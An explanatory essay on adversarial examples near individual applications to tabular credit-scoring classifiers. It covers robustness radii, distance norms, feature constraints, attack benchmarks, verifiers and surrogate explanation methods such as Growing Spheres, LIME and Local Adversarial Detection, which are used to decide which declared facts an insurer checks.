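# Explaining a model's defences through adversarial examples near a given input

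## Declared data, true data and the decision boundary

Many banks and insurers use a machine-learning model to decide on applications. The model, trained on past cases, accepts or rejects each application based on the facts the applicant entered in a form. When an application lies close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection, a small change to one fact can reverse the decision. People who study attacks on such models search for these changes because a dishonest applicant could use them. People who want to explain a model's decisions also search for them, because they show which facts a decision depended on. Searching for such changes around one application can therefore help defend the model by identifying the facts that someone should verify before the company relies on the decision.

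*Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (Renard, Laugel and colleagues, 2018) sets out this idea for credit insurance, which covers a loan if the borrower fails to repay. In its example, built from a public set of German loan records, the model would reject an applicant aged 47, but it accepts the applicant if they enter 46 instead, changing nothing else.

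The model here is a *classifier*, which assigns each input to one of several classes, such as accept or reject. An input is a list of values, one for each *feature*, such as age, income or loan amount. The *input space* is the set of all possible lists, including many that no real person would submit. Classifiers with two classes often work in two steps, as described in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022). A function f turns the input x into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier then gives one answer if f(x) is greater than 1/2 and the other if it is not. The *decision boundary* is the set of points in the input space where the answer changes. With this kind of score, it lies where f crosses 1/2. For the applicant above, with every other value held fixed, the boundary is somewhere between 46 and 47.

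Renard and colleagues treat the classifier as a *black box*, which people can send inputs to and read answers from but cannot look inside. This suits a defence that has to work with whatever model the company runs. Attackers are often in the same position. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term for attacks by people who can query a model but know little or nothing else about it, and considers these the most practical attacks.

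The *declared input* is the list of values the applicant submits, and the *true input* is the list of correct values. In the example, they differ in one value. The classifier and anyone who later studies its answer receive only the declared input. For security reasons, Renard and colleagues treat every application as suspect.

### Pictures and forms

An *adversarial example* is an input close to a given one that the classifier puts in a different class. In an attack, someone alters the input on purpose to get that result. The best-known cases involve images, although NIST traces early ones to spam filters in 2004, about a decade before the term appeared.

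An attacker can slightly change the pixel values in a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it "dog". A person looking at the altered picture still sees a cat and can tell that the classifier is wrong. People make mistakes too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, a 2018 experiment with briefly shown images, most participants were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. But someone with time to look can usually tell what the picture shows.

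An imperceptible change is harder to define for forms than for images. Kireev and colleagues point out that every number in an image represents the colour of a pixel, while the columns of a table may hold different kinds of information, such as salary, age and marital status. They give the example of a fraud detector that reads the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it, and ask whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. They prefer to measure a change by what it costs the attacker.

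A bigger obstacle, to my mind the decisive one for insurance, is missing from that list.

Renard and colleagues note that a loan application has no true label to compare with the classifier's output today, because any default would happen in the future.

Waiting reveals outcomes only for accepted applicants, because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds it also in school admissions and in bail decisions, where a court learns about reoffending only from the defendants it releases. The share of missing outcomes can be very large. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) uses records from the lending platform LendingClub for 2012, when 337,277 of 390,644 applications, about 86%, were rejected. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalyses a German bank's data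 on 9,780 applications, with repayment known only for the 4,000 that the bank accepted.

The insurer cannot know today whether this person will repay. It also does not know whether this person is 46, but it could quickly check that with an identity card. A defence that checks the declared facts can therefore work without the repayment label.

The missing label also causes a problem for the definition of an adversarial example. NIST defines one as a modified sample that "induces misclassification or misbehavior", and Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that misclassification is essential. Freiesleben's example is an image classifier that never errs. Near a picture of a 3 there may be a picture that looks like a 9, which the classifier correctly labels as a 9. The second picture is classified differently from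 the first, but it doesn't fool the classifier. Freiesleben accepts that, on this view, an input without a true label cannot be adversarial.

Taken strictly, that requirement would leave an insurer with no adversarial examples on the day it decides. The wider definition above drops it and requires only that a nearby input gets a different class, which queries can establish. Freiesleben's stricter version does help clarify the case of the 47-year-old, though. Accepting a form that says 46 may be right for a person who is 46, so the classifier has perhaps made no mistake about the form, which describes someone other than the 47-year-old.

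### Whether one lies nearby, and whether this is one

The question of whether an adversarial example lies near this input is easy to confuse with the question of whether someone altered this input to get a better answer, which would make it an adversarial example itself.

Whether the decision boundary lies near a submitted form depends on the classifier and that form. Queries can provide much of the answer. If the form gives the applicant's age as 46, for example, a tester can resubmit it with the age changed to 47 and see whether the decision changes. Queries cannot show whether the applicant altered the form, because a truthful 46-year-old and a 47-year-old who writes 46 can submit identical forms, which the classifier scores the same.

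Closeness to the decision boundary means that a small lie would have been enough to change the decision, but it doesn't show whether the applicant lied. The truthful 46-year-old has an adversarial example one year away. An applicant who declares five times their true salary may land deep inside the accepted region, where no small change reverses the decision.

The attacker knows the true input and looks for a nearby one that gets a better answer. The defender sees only the declared input, so looks for nearby inputs that get a worse answer, any of which could be the true one. For example, if the model accepts a declared age of 46 but would reject 47, the person might be 47 and have had a motive to lie.

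Tramèr (2021) proves a formal connection between the two questions in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a classifier answers correctly everywhere within a distance ε/2 of a genuine input. Suppose also that a safeguard searches everything within ε/2 of each incoming input and refuses to classify that input if any point there gets a different class. The combined system withstands alterations of up to ε, twice the original distance.

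The proof uses the point halfway between the genuine input and the altered one. If an attacker moves the genuine input by ε and the safeguard lets the result through with a wrong class, then every point within ε/2 of the altered input has that wrong class, including the halfway point. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of the genuine input, where the classifier is correct by assumption, so it would have to be classified both correctly and incorrectly, which is impossible.

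The safeguard refuses any input with a differently classified neighbour, whether or not anyone has altered it. If one year counts as near, it therefore refuses the truthful 46-year-old along with the liar. Tramèr also calls the construction inefficient, since it has to search a whole neighbourhood. The theorem assumes correct labels, which the insurer does not have, and gives no way to tell the two applicants apart.

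### Explanations, robust models and detectors

Someone who will verify an application needs to see what the search found in a readable form. *Feature importance* scores each feature by its influence on the prediction. A *surrogate model* is a simple, readable model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the classifier; a *local surrogate* imitates it in only one region. A *counterfactual explanation* shows a nearby input with a different outcome. In Freiesleben's loan example, the bank would have accepted the applicant if their salary had been €5,000 a year higher and they had had one fewer outstanding loan.

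Explanations like these can also help an attacker. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a standard approximation. Close to an input x₀, a smooth score f(x) is roughly f(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where w lists how fast the score changes with each feature. The features with large entries in w matter most for this prediction, and changing them moves the score fastest.

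The same survey distinguishes two kinds of defence. Let x₀ be a genuine input with correct label y, and x* an altered version of it. The first kind makes the model robust by building a new model f′ that gives both inputs the correct label, so f′(x*) = f′(x₀) = y. The second is a *detector*, a procedure that labels an input as manipulated or not and can leave the classifier unchanged.

Developers often make models more robust through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested this on LendingClub data, using attacks that could change only the features an applicant controls. Training against one attack gave strong protection against that attack, good protection against others that follow the model's gradients, and weak protection against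 random corruption of the values. The researchers also observe that most research on robustness still concerns images and text.

Even a very robust lending model has a decision boundary, because a lender wants different answers for different people, and some applicants will be very close to it. A small lie can still get them approved, which is a reason to check the inputs as well as improve the model.

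The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the clause of the EU's AI Act that covers robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. The clause calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The word "designed" refers to the applicant's purpose, which the model's input data does not record.

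### A form with four declarations

In an invented example, an applicant declares a stable job (J), savings (S), no earlier default (D) and home ownership (H). The model accepts the applicant if J holds and at least one of S and D holds, that is, if J ∧ (S ∨ D) is true.

The input space has 2⁴ = 16 points. The model accepts six of them, because J must be yes, three of the four combinations of S and D are accepted, and H can take either value. The applicant declared yes to all four questions. The true input could be any of the 16 points, and the model would reject ten of them. If the applicant has no stable job and the other three answers are true, the model has accepted someone it would have rejected on the true data. A false claim to own a home doesn't change the decision, because H does not appear in the rule. If the model is a black box, the insurer cannot read the rule and has to find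 this out by submitting forms.

### The 2018 proposal

Renard and colleagues proposed showing a human expert the facts on which the decision locally depends, so that the expert can check them. Their method approximates the nearest part of the decision boundary with a small decision tree and lists the features that matter most there. The expert, or another program, then asks the applicant for evidence on those features. If income is the only one that would significantly change the prediction, a single proof of income is enough to counter the attack. The method identifies where a lie would have been useful, but it does not label any application as false, despite the word "detecting" in the paper's title. The applicant's documents are needed to determine whether there was a lie. Renard and colleagues presented this as ongoing work at a workshop on adversarial learning in Dublin in September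 2018.

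## How close a decision is to changing

To find the part of the decision boundary nearest to an application, someone first has to choose how to measure the distance between two forms. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard definition of local robustness. Write κ(x) for the class that the classifier gives an input x, v for the declared input, and ‖x − v‖ for the distance between them. The classifier is *locally robust* at v for a distance ε if every x in the input space satisfies

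‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ⟹ κ(x) = κ(v).

An x that violates this condition is an adversarial example for distance ε. The *robustness radius* of v is the distance to the nearest input with a different class:

r(v) = inf { ‖x − v‖ : κ(x) ≠ κ(v) }.

The formula uses "inf", the greatest lower bound, because the other class may not include the boundary. The classifier is locally robust at v for every distance below r(v) and for none above it. A prediction with a small radius is *fragile*.

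Every classifier with continuous features makes some fragile predictions. Any series of steps no longer than ε from an accepted input to a rejected one must include a step that changes the class. Izza and Marques-Silva argue that trying to certify a whole model as robust is futile. It is more useful to measure the radius around the particular application within which the decision stays the same.

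### Four measures of a lie

Let δᵢ be the difference between the declared and the true value of feature i. Four common measures of distance, called norms, correspond to different kinds of lie:

- l0 counts the features with a nonzero δᵢ. It is small when few facts are false, however large each lie is.
- l1 adds up the sizes |δᵢ|. It is small when the total amount of lying is small.
- l2 is the straight-line distance √(Σδᵢ²). One large lie adds more to it than several small ones with the same total.
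- l∞ is the largest |δᵢ|. It is small when no single fact is far off, even if every fact is slightly false.

Suppose an insurer accepts applicants when their income in thousands plus half their years of employment is at least 40. An applicant who declares an income of 38 thousand and 6 years of employment scores 38 + 3 = 41, which is 1 above the threshold. If only the income is false, the lie changed the decision only if the true income is below 37 thousand, meaning the applicant overstated it by more than 1 thousand. If only the employment is false, the lie changed the decision only if the true figure is below 4 years, an overstatement of more than 2 years.

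An applicant can also combine two smaller lies. For a rule that adds up weighted features, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by a number calculated from the weights, which here are 1 and 0.5. Under l2 the divisor is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118, so the distance is 0.894 and the nearest boundary point is an income of 37.2 with 5.6 years. Under l∞ the divisor is the sum of the weights, 1.5, and under l1 it is the larger weight, 1.

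These distances add thousands of euros to years, which makes little sense. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies among applicants. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for income and 5 for employment.

| Norm | Distance, original units | Nearest boundary point (income, years) | Distance, standard deviations | Nearest boundary point (income, years) |
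|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 37, 6 | 0.1 | 37, 6 |
| l2 | 0.894 | 37.2, 5.6 | 0.097 | 37.06, 5.88 |
| l∞ | 0.667 | 37.33, 5.33 | 0.08 | 37.2, 5.6 |

The l0 distance is 1 on either scale, because it counts lies regardless of units and one lie is enough. The other norms depend heavily on scale. In the original units, the smallest lie about employment is twice as large as the smallest lie about income (2 against 1). In standard deviations, it is four times as large (0.4 against 0.1). If the insurer had recorded income in single euros, the income lie would measure 1,000 and the employment lie 2, and the nearest boundary point under l2 would be almost exactly two fewer years of employment at the declared income. Changing the unit alone would therefore shift suspicion from the payslip to the employment record.

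Researchers measure the size of a change on different scales. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, divide each change by the feature's standard deviation, so a given change counts for more in a feature that hardly varies. They also use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. If income and years of employment usually rise together, raising one while lowering the other counts as a bigger change than raising both by the same amounts.

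*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), an attack on neural networks for tabular data, divides by the feature's range instead and by default allows changes of up to a thirtieth of that range. One extreme record can distort this scale. In the LendingClub records described by Niewzwaag and colleagues, before outliers are removed, three quarters of borrowers earn $90,000 or less, but the highest income is $8,706,582. A thirtieth of that range is about $290,000, or nearly five standard deviations. An insurer could avoid this by basing the scale on what it costs to lie about each fact, which is close to the approach Kireev and colleagues prefer.

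### Which nearby points are possible applications

Many points near a given application could not be real applications. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore add a condition ξ(x), which is true only for possible inputs, and require the class to stay the same only at those inputs. The constrained radius is the distance to the nearest possible input with a different class. It can't be smaller than the unconstrained radius, because the condition only rules out candidates.

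Suppose the form in the example accepts only whole years. An income of 37.2 with 5.6 years is then impossible. In the original units under l2, the nearest possible rejections have 6 years and an income just below 37, so the radius rises from 0.894 to 1. Someone with an income of 38 and 4 years scores exactly 40, which is enough for acceptance, so a lie about employment alone now changes the decision only if the true figure is 3 years or less.

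Constraints on tabular data are mostly of four types. Some features are fixed. A categorical feature, such as home ownership, takes exactly one of its listed values. Numerical features have ranges. Features can also depend on each other. For example, the monthly instalment on a loan follows from its amount, interest rate and term.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark for attacks on tabular models, takes its credit data from LendingClub. It holds fixed the 19 features that the lender controls, sets each feature's range by its minimum and maximum in the training data, and adds formulas for the relations between features.

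Writing such formulas by hand takes expertise, so Ben-Tov and colleagues extract them from the data. Their program looks for combinations of conditions that almost never hold together. For example, a web page whose links are all empty can't have 20% of its links leading to other sites. They keep a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, since a single malformed record would otherwise eliminate a good rule. With this tolerance, an unusual but real insurance applicant may break a rule, and the search would then skip the point that describes the applicant's true facts.

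Which features to fix also depends on the purpose. He and colleagues list age and gender as features that an attack should leave alone, partly on ethical grounds. That would exclude the 47-year-old who writes 46, because applicants can misstate their age even though they can't change it. A defender should fix the values that the applicant can't misreport, such as a record that the insurer gets directly from a credit bureau.

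### What constrained attacks have found

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest results on credit data. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, learn in advance from many artificial tables. To make a prediction, they take a set of labelled examples and the new row as input, without further training. Djilani and colleagues compared two such models with seven other models, using an attack that first follows the model's gradients and then runs a genetic search, keeping only records that satisfy the constraints. The attacker had full access to the model.

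The table shows the percentage of bad loans in LendingClub data that some of these models classified correctly, before and after the attack.

| Model | Original data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network that selects features) | 66.0 | 52.6 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 | 10.3 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 |
| RLN (regularised neural network) | 68.1 | 0.0 |

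Performance on the original data hardly predicts performance under attack. RLN does slightly better than STG on the original data, but its performance falls to zero under attack. Doubling the distance that the attacker could move an input hardly changed the results for the two foundation models on these data, so the smaller distance was already enough to change most of the predictions that the attack could change at all.

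In Simonetto and colleagues' tests on credit data, adversarial training raised the TabTransformer model's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, but it made two other models fail even on unaltered records.

Niewzwaag and colleagues changed only features that applicants control, such as income, debts and the purpose of the loan, and found much less damage. They measured the ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one. For logistic regression it fell from 0.904 to 0.862, and the model predicted about 7% fewer defaults. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Djilani and colleagues counted the bad loans that an attacker could push across the boundary, while the AUC measures how well the model ranks all the loans. But the smaller set of features probably explains part of the difference, and it is closer to what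 a real applicant could change.

Ignoring constraints on the data can lead a tester to overestimate or underestimate a model's robustness. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier of network traffic in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the classifier's predictions, but many of the altered records were impossible, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Forcing the altered records back into valid form at the end reduced the figure to 42.9%. A2PM, a method designed for tables, changed 89.2% of predictions while respecting the constraints.

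The search has to respect the constraints while it runs. Otherwise, counting the impossible records as successes gives a figure that mostly describes inputs nobody could send, and discounting them afterwards makes the model look safer than it is, because the search was looking in the wrong places. On Silva and colleagues' own score, which penalises unrealistic records, the model got 83 out of 100 against the unsuitable attacks. Against suitable ones it averaged 65 and got 13 in the worst case.

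### Growing Spheres

An insurer that can only query its model needs a search that works without gradients. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, propose one called Growing Spheres. Given an application x, it looks for an input e with a different class that makes this cost small:

‖x − e‖₂ + γ‖x − e‖₀.

The first term keeps e close to the input, the second keeps the number of changed features low, and γ sets the balance between them. Minimising both at once is difficult without access to the model's internals, so the method handles them one at a time.

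1. Draw n random points in a ball of radius η around x and query the classifier at each.
2. If any point has the other class, halve η and draw again. Continue until no sampled point in the ball has the other class.
3. Draw n points in the layer between η and 2η, then between 2η and 3η, and so on. Stop at the first layer that contains a point of the other class and keep the closest such point as e.
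4. Among the features that differ between e and x, restore the one with the smallest change to its original value and query again. Repeat while the class stays different from that of x, and return the last version for which it did.

The published pseudocode appears to contain an error at step 3, where it sets up the layer from η to 2η but moves on to the next one before drawing any points. This matters most when step 2 has just halved the radius. The previous ball, of radius 2η, contained a point of the other class and the new ball apparently doesn't, so the nearest such points probably lie in the skipped layer. An implementation should sample that layer first.

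For the applicant with an income of 38 and 6 years of employment, suppose step 3 finds an income of 36.9 with 5.2 years, which scores 39.5 and is rejected. In the original units, income has changed by 1.1 and employment by 0.8, so step 4 restores the years of employment first. An income of 36.9 with 6 years scores 39.9, still a rejection, and the answer now involves income alone. In standard deviations, the changes are 0.11 for income and 0.16 for employment, so step 4 restores income first. The score rises to 40.6, the model accepts, and the method stops with both features in its answer. It misses the one-feature answer because it never tries the features in another order.

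Laugel and colleagues tried the method on a random forest that uses 58 features to predict whether a news article will get more than 1,400 shares. For one article predicted to be "not popular", the change that the method found involved only two features, both about the past popularity of the article's links and keywords. They accept that the method may generate absurd inputs, because they want to understand the classifier whether or not it is right. An insurer would have to add the constraints from the previous section and query the model only with applications that could exist.

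### What random search misses

Random sampling gets much less reliable as the number of features grows. Suppose the boundary is flat near the application and lies at distance r, and that a search draws points evenly from a larger ball of radius ρ. The points beyond the boundary form a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut removes from a ball. This cap fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(ρ² − r²), centred on the nearest boundary point. With d features, the volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the cap's share of the large ball is at most

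½ (1 − r²/ρ²)^(d/2).

If a ball's radius is twice the true distance to the boundary (ρ = 2r), the cap beyond the boundary holds about 20% of the ball's volume with 2 features, about 4% with 10, and about 0.002% with 58. Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 points at a time. In 58 dimensions, a batch of that size would contain on average 0.2 points beyond the boundary, so most batches would contain none. Growing Spheres draws a new batch for every layer, which gives it more chances to find such a point, but each batch requires another 10,000 queries.

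Few directions lead to the decision boundary quickly, so an attacker who can find them has a big advantage. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage on network traffic data in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model's output, used the network's gradients to choose changes to the inputs, and tried those changes on the real model. For comparison, they added random noise with the same maximum size per feature.

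On one dataset, adversarially chosen changes of up to half a standard deviation altered 64.7% of XGBoost's predictions, while random noise within the same limit altered 26.1%. For the foundation model TabPFN-2.5, the largest gap between the two was 54 percentage points. TabICL was an exception on the other dataset, where large random noise had nearly as much effect as the chosen changes. The experiment let every feature change and didn't enforce relations between features, so it is better evidence about search methods than about real attackers.

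### Upper and lower bounds

If a search finds a differently classified input at distance d, the radius is at most d. It may be smaller, because the search may have missed a closer input. A search that finds no such input doesn't establish any bound on the radius.

Proving that the radius is at least ε requires showing that the classifier's decision stays the same at every point within ε. A *verifier* is a program that proves a classifier locally robust at an input, finds a counterexample, or reports that it cannot decide. If a verifier proves robustness within ε and a search has found an adversarial example at distance d, then ε ≤ r(v) ≤ d, and further attempts at distances between ε and d can narrow the gap.

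Under the income rule, if both declared values may be off by up to ε, the lowest possible score is 41 − 1.5ε, which stays at or above 40 as long as ε is at most 2/3. This limit matches the l∞ distance in the table above, and the proof covers infinitely many applications without testing any of them.

However, the proof depends on the formula. With a black box and continuous features, no finite number of queries can replace it, because the answer might change between any two tested points. For the four yes-or-no declarations in the earlier example, 16 queries cover every combination. A company that owns its model can give a verifier full access, while an outside tester with query access can usually get only upper bounds.

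Exact methods for tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost, are about a decade old. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so each of its leaves covers a box in the input space. An ensemble adds up the values of many trees, so its score is constant within each region where one leaf from every tree overlaps.

Suppose a model adds the outputs of two trees and accepts an applicant if the sum is at least 0. One tree gives 2 for an income of at least 37 and −1 otherwise, and the other gives 1 for at least 4 years of employment and −2 otherwise. Of the four combinations of leaves, only low income with short employment has a negative sum, −3. The applicant who declares an income of 38 and 6 years of employment would therefore be rejected only if the true figures were below both thresholds, so changing one feature at a time would never lead to a rejection.

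With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, too many to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The variables record the answer to each threshold question, the constraints keep the answers consistent, and the solver minimises the distance to an input with the other class. If the solver finishes, it gives the exact radius, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

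Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, found a faster way to get a lower bound on the radius. They used the fact that a set of boxes has a common point whenever every two of them overlap. Their method merges trees in small groups and adds up the worst case for each group. One input may not be able to produce every group's worst case, so the true radius can be larger than the bound but never smaller.

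Neural network verifiers also work with worst cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the usual design for networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The verifier calculates bounds on every unit, layer by layer, and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over its rivals. If that bound is positive, the verifier has proved that the prediction stays the same for all the inputs being checked.

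The bound is often too loose. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts z − z between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. When the bound is too loose, the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. Each split tightens the bounds but can double the number of cases, so practical verifiers have a time limit and sometimes end without an answer.

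The largest experiments by De Palma and colleagues use image networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, including a handwritten-digit classifier with about 230,000. At that size their method, which uses a verifier to compute explanations, still finds counterexamples for some groups of pixels, but other queries time out. These networks also had special training that makes proofs easier, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

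Credit models can be far smaller. Simonetto and colleagues describe one for the LendingClub data with 112 units in its hidden layers, and Niewzwaag and colleagues tested a neural network with 450. A verifier is much more likely to finish on networks of that size, although the relations between features add work. Izza and Marques-Silva note that robustness tools built on automated reasoning leave these relations out. A proof that ignores them is still valid, because it covers all possible applications as well as impossible ones, but a counterexample needs a further check because it may describe an impossible application.

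## From the nearest boundary to a list of facts to check

A search such as Growing Spheres returns one nearby application that gets a different decision, which shows one lie that would have worked. Other lies may be nearly as small, and someone deciding which documents to request needs to know about those too. A local surrogate can help because it is a simple, readable model that describes a stretch of the decision boundary rather than a single point.

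### Building a local surrogate

Most methods follow one recipe, which Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, lay out:

1. Generate inputs around the application.
2. Query the classifier for the class of each one.
3. Optionally, give more weight to inputs closer to the application.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a linear model or a small decision tree, to these inputs and answers.

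The explanation is the linear model's coefficients or the tree's splits. The methods differ mainly in steps 1 and 3, which determine which part of the classifier the simple model approximates.

A simple model can imitate a complicated classifier only over a limited area. Laugel (2020), in *Local Post-hoc Interpretability for Black-box Classifiers*, illustrates this with an artificial dataset of two interleaved half-moons. A decision tree imitating the classifier needed 31 nodes to reach an agreement score of at least 0.95 over most of the data. As the area shrank, 19 nodes were enough, then 7, and in the smallest area a straight line was enough.

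Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of this area *coverage* and found that changing it can reverse an explanation. When they widened the area around one point, the coefficient of one feature went from negative to positive. The same fact can therefore appear to help or hurt an application, depending on the coverage the analyst chose.

### Where LIME takes its samples

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in 2016. LIME draws inputs from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, regardless of where the application lies. It gets the classifier's probability for each input and fits a linear regression to these probabilities, weighting each input by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the application. The default width σ is 0.75√d, where d is the number of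 features.

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) argues that these weights are not enough to make the explanation local, because features that matter across the whole dataset can hide those that matter only near this application.

In an invented example, a model judges applicants by income and years of employment, both measured in standard deviations from the average. It accepts everyone with an income above 0.5, rejects everyone with an income below −0.5, and accepts those in between only if their employment is above average. The model accepts an applicant who declares an income of 0 and employment of 0.1. If only one of these facts is false, a lie of slightly more than 0.1 about employment would have been enough to change the decision, while a lie about income would have had to exceed 0.5, so employment is the fact to check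 first.

The table gives the coefficients that a linear regression would find with very many samples, assuming the features are independent. In the second row, the model has 18 more features that don't affect its decision.

| Samples | Income | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Whole dataset, LIME's weights, 20 features | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Whole dataset, LIME's weights, 2 features | 0.47 | 0.39 |
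| Within 0.3 of the nearest boundary point, equal weights, 2 features | 0 | 2.83 |

LIME ranks income first in both cases. With 20 features, its weights hardly change the result, because σ grows with the number of features while the distances that matter to this applicant stay the same.

With many features, reducing σ leaves the regression dependent on a few samples that are still far from the application, because the samples come from the whole dataset and hardly any land nearby. For an application at the average of 20 independent features, the chance that a sample falls within a distance of one standard deviation is about 1 in 6 billion, compared with 39% for 2 features. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) also note in *ABLE* that a small σ makes LIME's explanations less stable. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports a similar weakness in LIME, which had difficulty detecting the variables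 that mattered locally in a model that follows different rules in different regions.

### Agreement near one application

To measure the problem, Laugel, Renard and their co-authors defined local fidelity. Let b be the classifier, s the surrogate and V a ball around the application x. Then

LocalFid(x, s) = Acc of s(xᵢ) against b(xᵢ), over points xᵢ drawn evenly from V.

In the simplest version, Acc is the share of points on which the two models agree. For linear surrogates, Laugel and colleagues use the AUC instead, which here measures how well the surrogate ranks accepted points above rejected ones. They express the radius of V as a fraction of the distance from x to the farthest record in the data.

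If V's radius is smaller than the robustness radius, V contains only one class. A surrogate that assigns that class to every input then agrees with the classifier everywhere in V, although it contains no information about the boundary. The AUC also can't be calculated. Laugel therefore treats the distance to the boundary as the smallest suitable radius. If V is very large, the score describes how well the surrogate imitates the classifier as a whole.

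### Sampling around the boundary point

Laugel and colleagues propose a remedy called Local Surrogate (LS), which uses Growing Spheres to find the nearest boundary point and then draws samples evenly from a ball around it. The samples then include both classes, which LIME can't guarantee near the application. In the example above, the last row of the table corresponds to this kind of sampling, and only employment has any effect there.

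They tested LS on random forests trained on one artificial and four public datasets. The table shows average local fidelity, measured by AUC, so a surrogate that ranked points at random would score 0.5.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, tuned width | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
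| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

LIME's score on the credit data is only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Tuning the width closes most of the gap on the half-moons, which have two features, but does little on the other datasets. That fits the calculation about distant samples. LS's score also varies less across applications in the credit data, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 0.21 for LIME.

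The 2018 paper describes the credit data as records of credit card defaults, but Laugel's thesis reports the same scores and calls the data German Credit. The caption of the results table gives a radius of 0.05, while the text gives 0.2. LS does best on all five datasets, so these discrepancies probably don't affect the ranking of the methods, but the 0.85 score needs checking before anyone quotes it as a result for German Credit.

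### Local Adversarial Detection

LS describes the boundary around one point only. An accepted applicant may be one small lie about income away from a rejection in one direction, and one small lie about debts away in another. The method that Renard and colleagues proposed for credit insurance, Local Adversarial Detection (LAD), looks in many directions:

1. Draw N inputs that the classifier puts in the other class. These are the *support points*.
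2. Connect the application to each support point with a straight segment. Draw M points on the segment and query the classifier at each.
3. On each segment, find the cut that best separates the two classes, and keep the point at that cut as a *boundary touchpoint*.
4. Draw P inputs from a small ball around each touchpoint and query the classifier at each.
5. Fit a shallow decision tree to all of these N × P inputs.
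6. Extract the tree's most important features and give them to the person who checks the application.

Step 3 chooses the cut with the highest *information gain*. The entropy of a group of points, of which a share p are accepted, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 if all the points have the same class and 1 if the classes are equally common. The information gain of a cut is the entropy of all the points on the segment minus the average entropy of the two sides, weighted by the number of points on each side.

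When a segment crosses the boundary once, the best cut is at the crossing. When it crosses more than once, the best cut may be at the wrong crossing. Suppose a segment has ten evenly spaced points, and that the classifier's answers, starting next to the application, are

A A R R A A A R R R,

where A means accept and R means reject. With five of each, the entropy is 1.

- A cut after the seventh point leaves five A and two R on the left (entropy 0.863) and only R on the right. The gain is 1 − 0.7 × 0.863 ≈ 0.40.
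- A cut after the second point leaves only A on the left, and three A and five R on the right (entropy 0.954). The gain is 1 − 0.8 × 0.954 ≈ 0.24.

LAD therefore picks a crossing about three quarters of the way along the segment and skips one about a quarter of the way along, even though a smaller lie would reach the earlier one. It could take the first change of class instead without any further queries.

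LAD's choice has some merit, because random forests can produce small pockets of one class that have little to do with the training data. Laugel looked at applications where this risk was high and checked whether the boundary points found by Growing Spheres were connected to a real training case of the same class. On the credit data, only 59% were. Someone who wants to understand the classifier's main pattern may prefer to ignore such pockets, but they still matter for a defence, because an applicant whose true facts fall in a rejected pocket needs only a small lie to get out of it.

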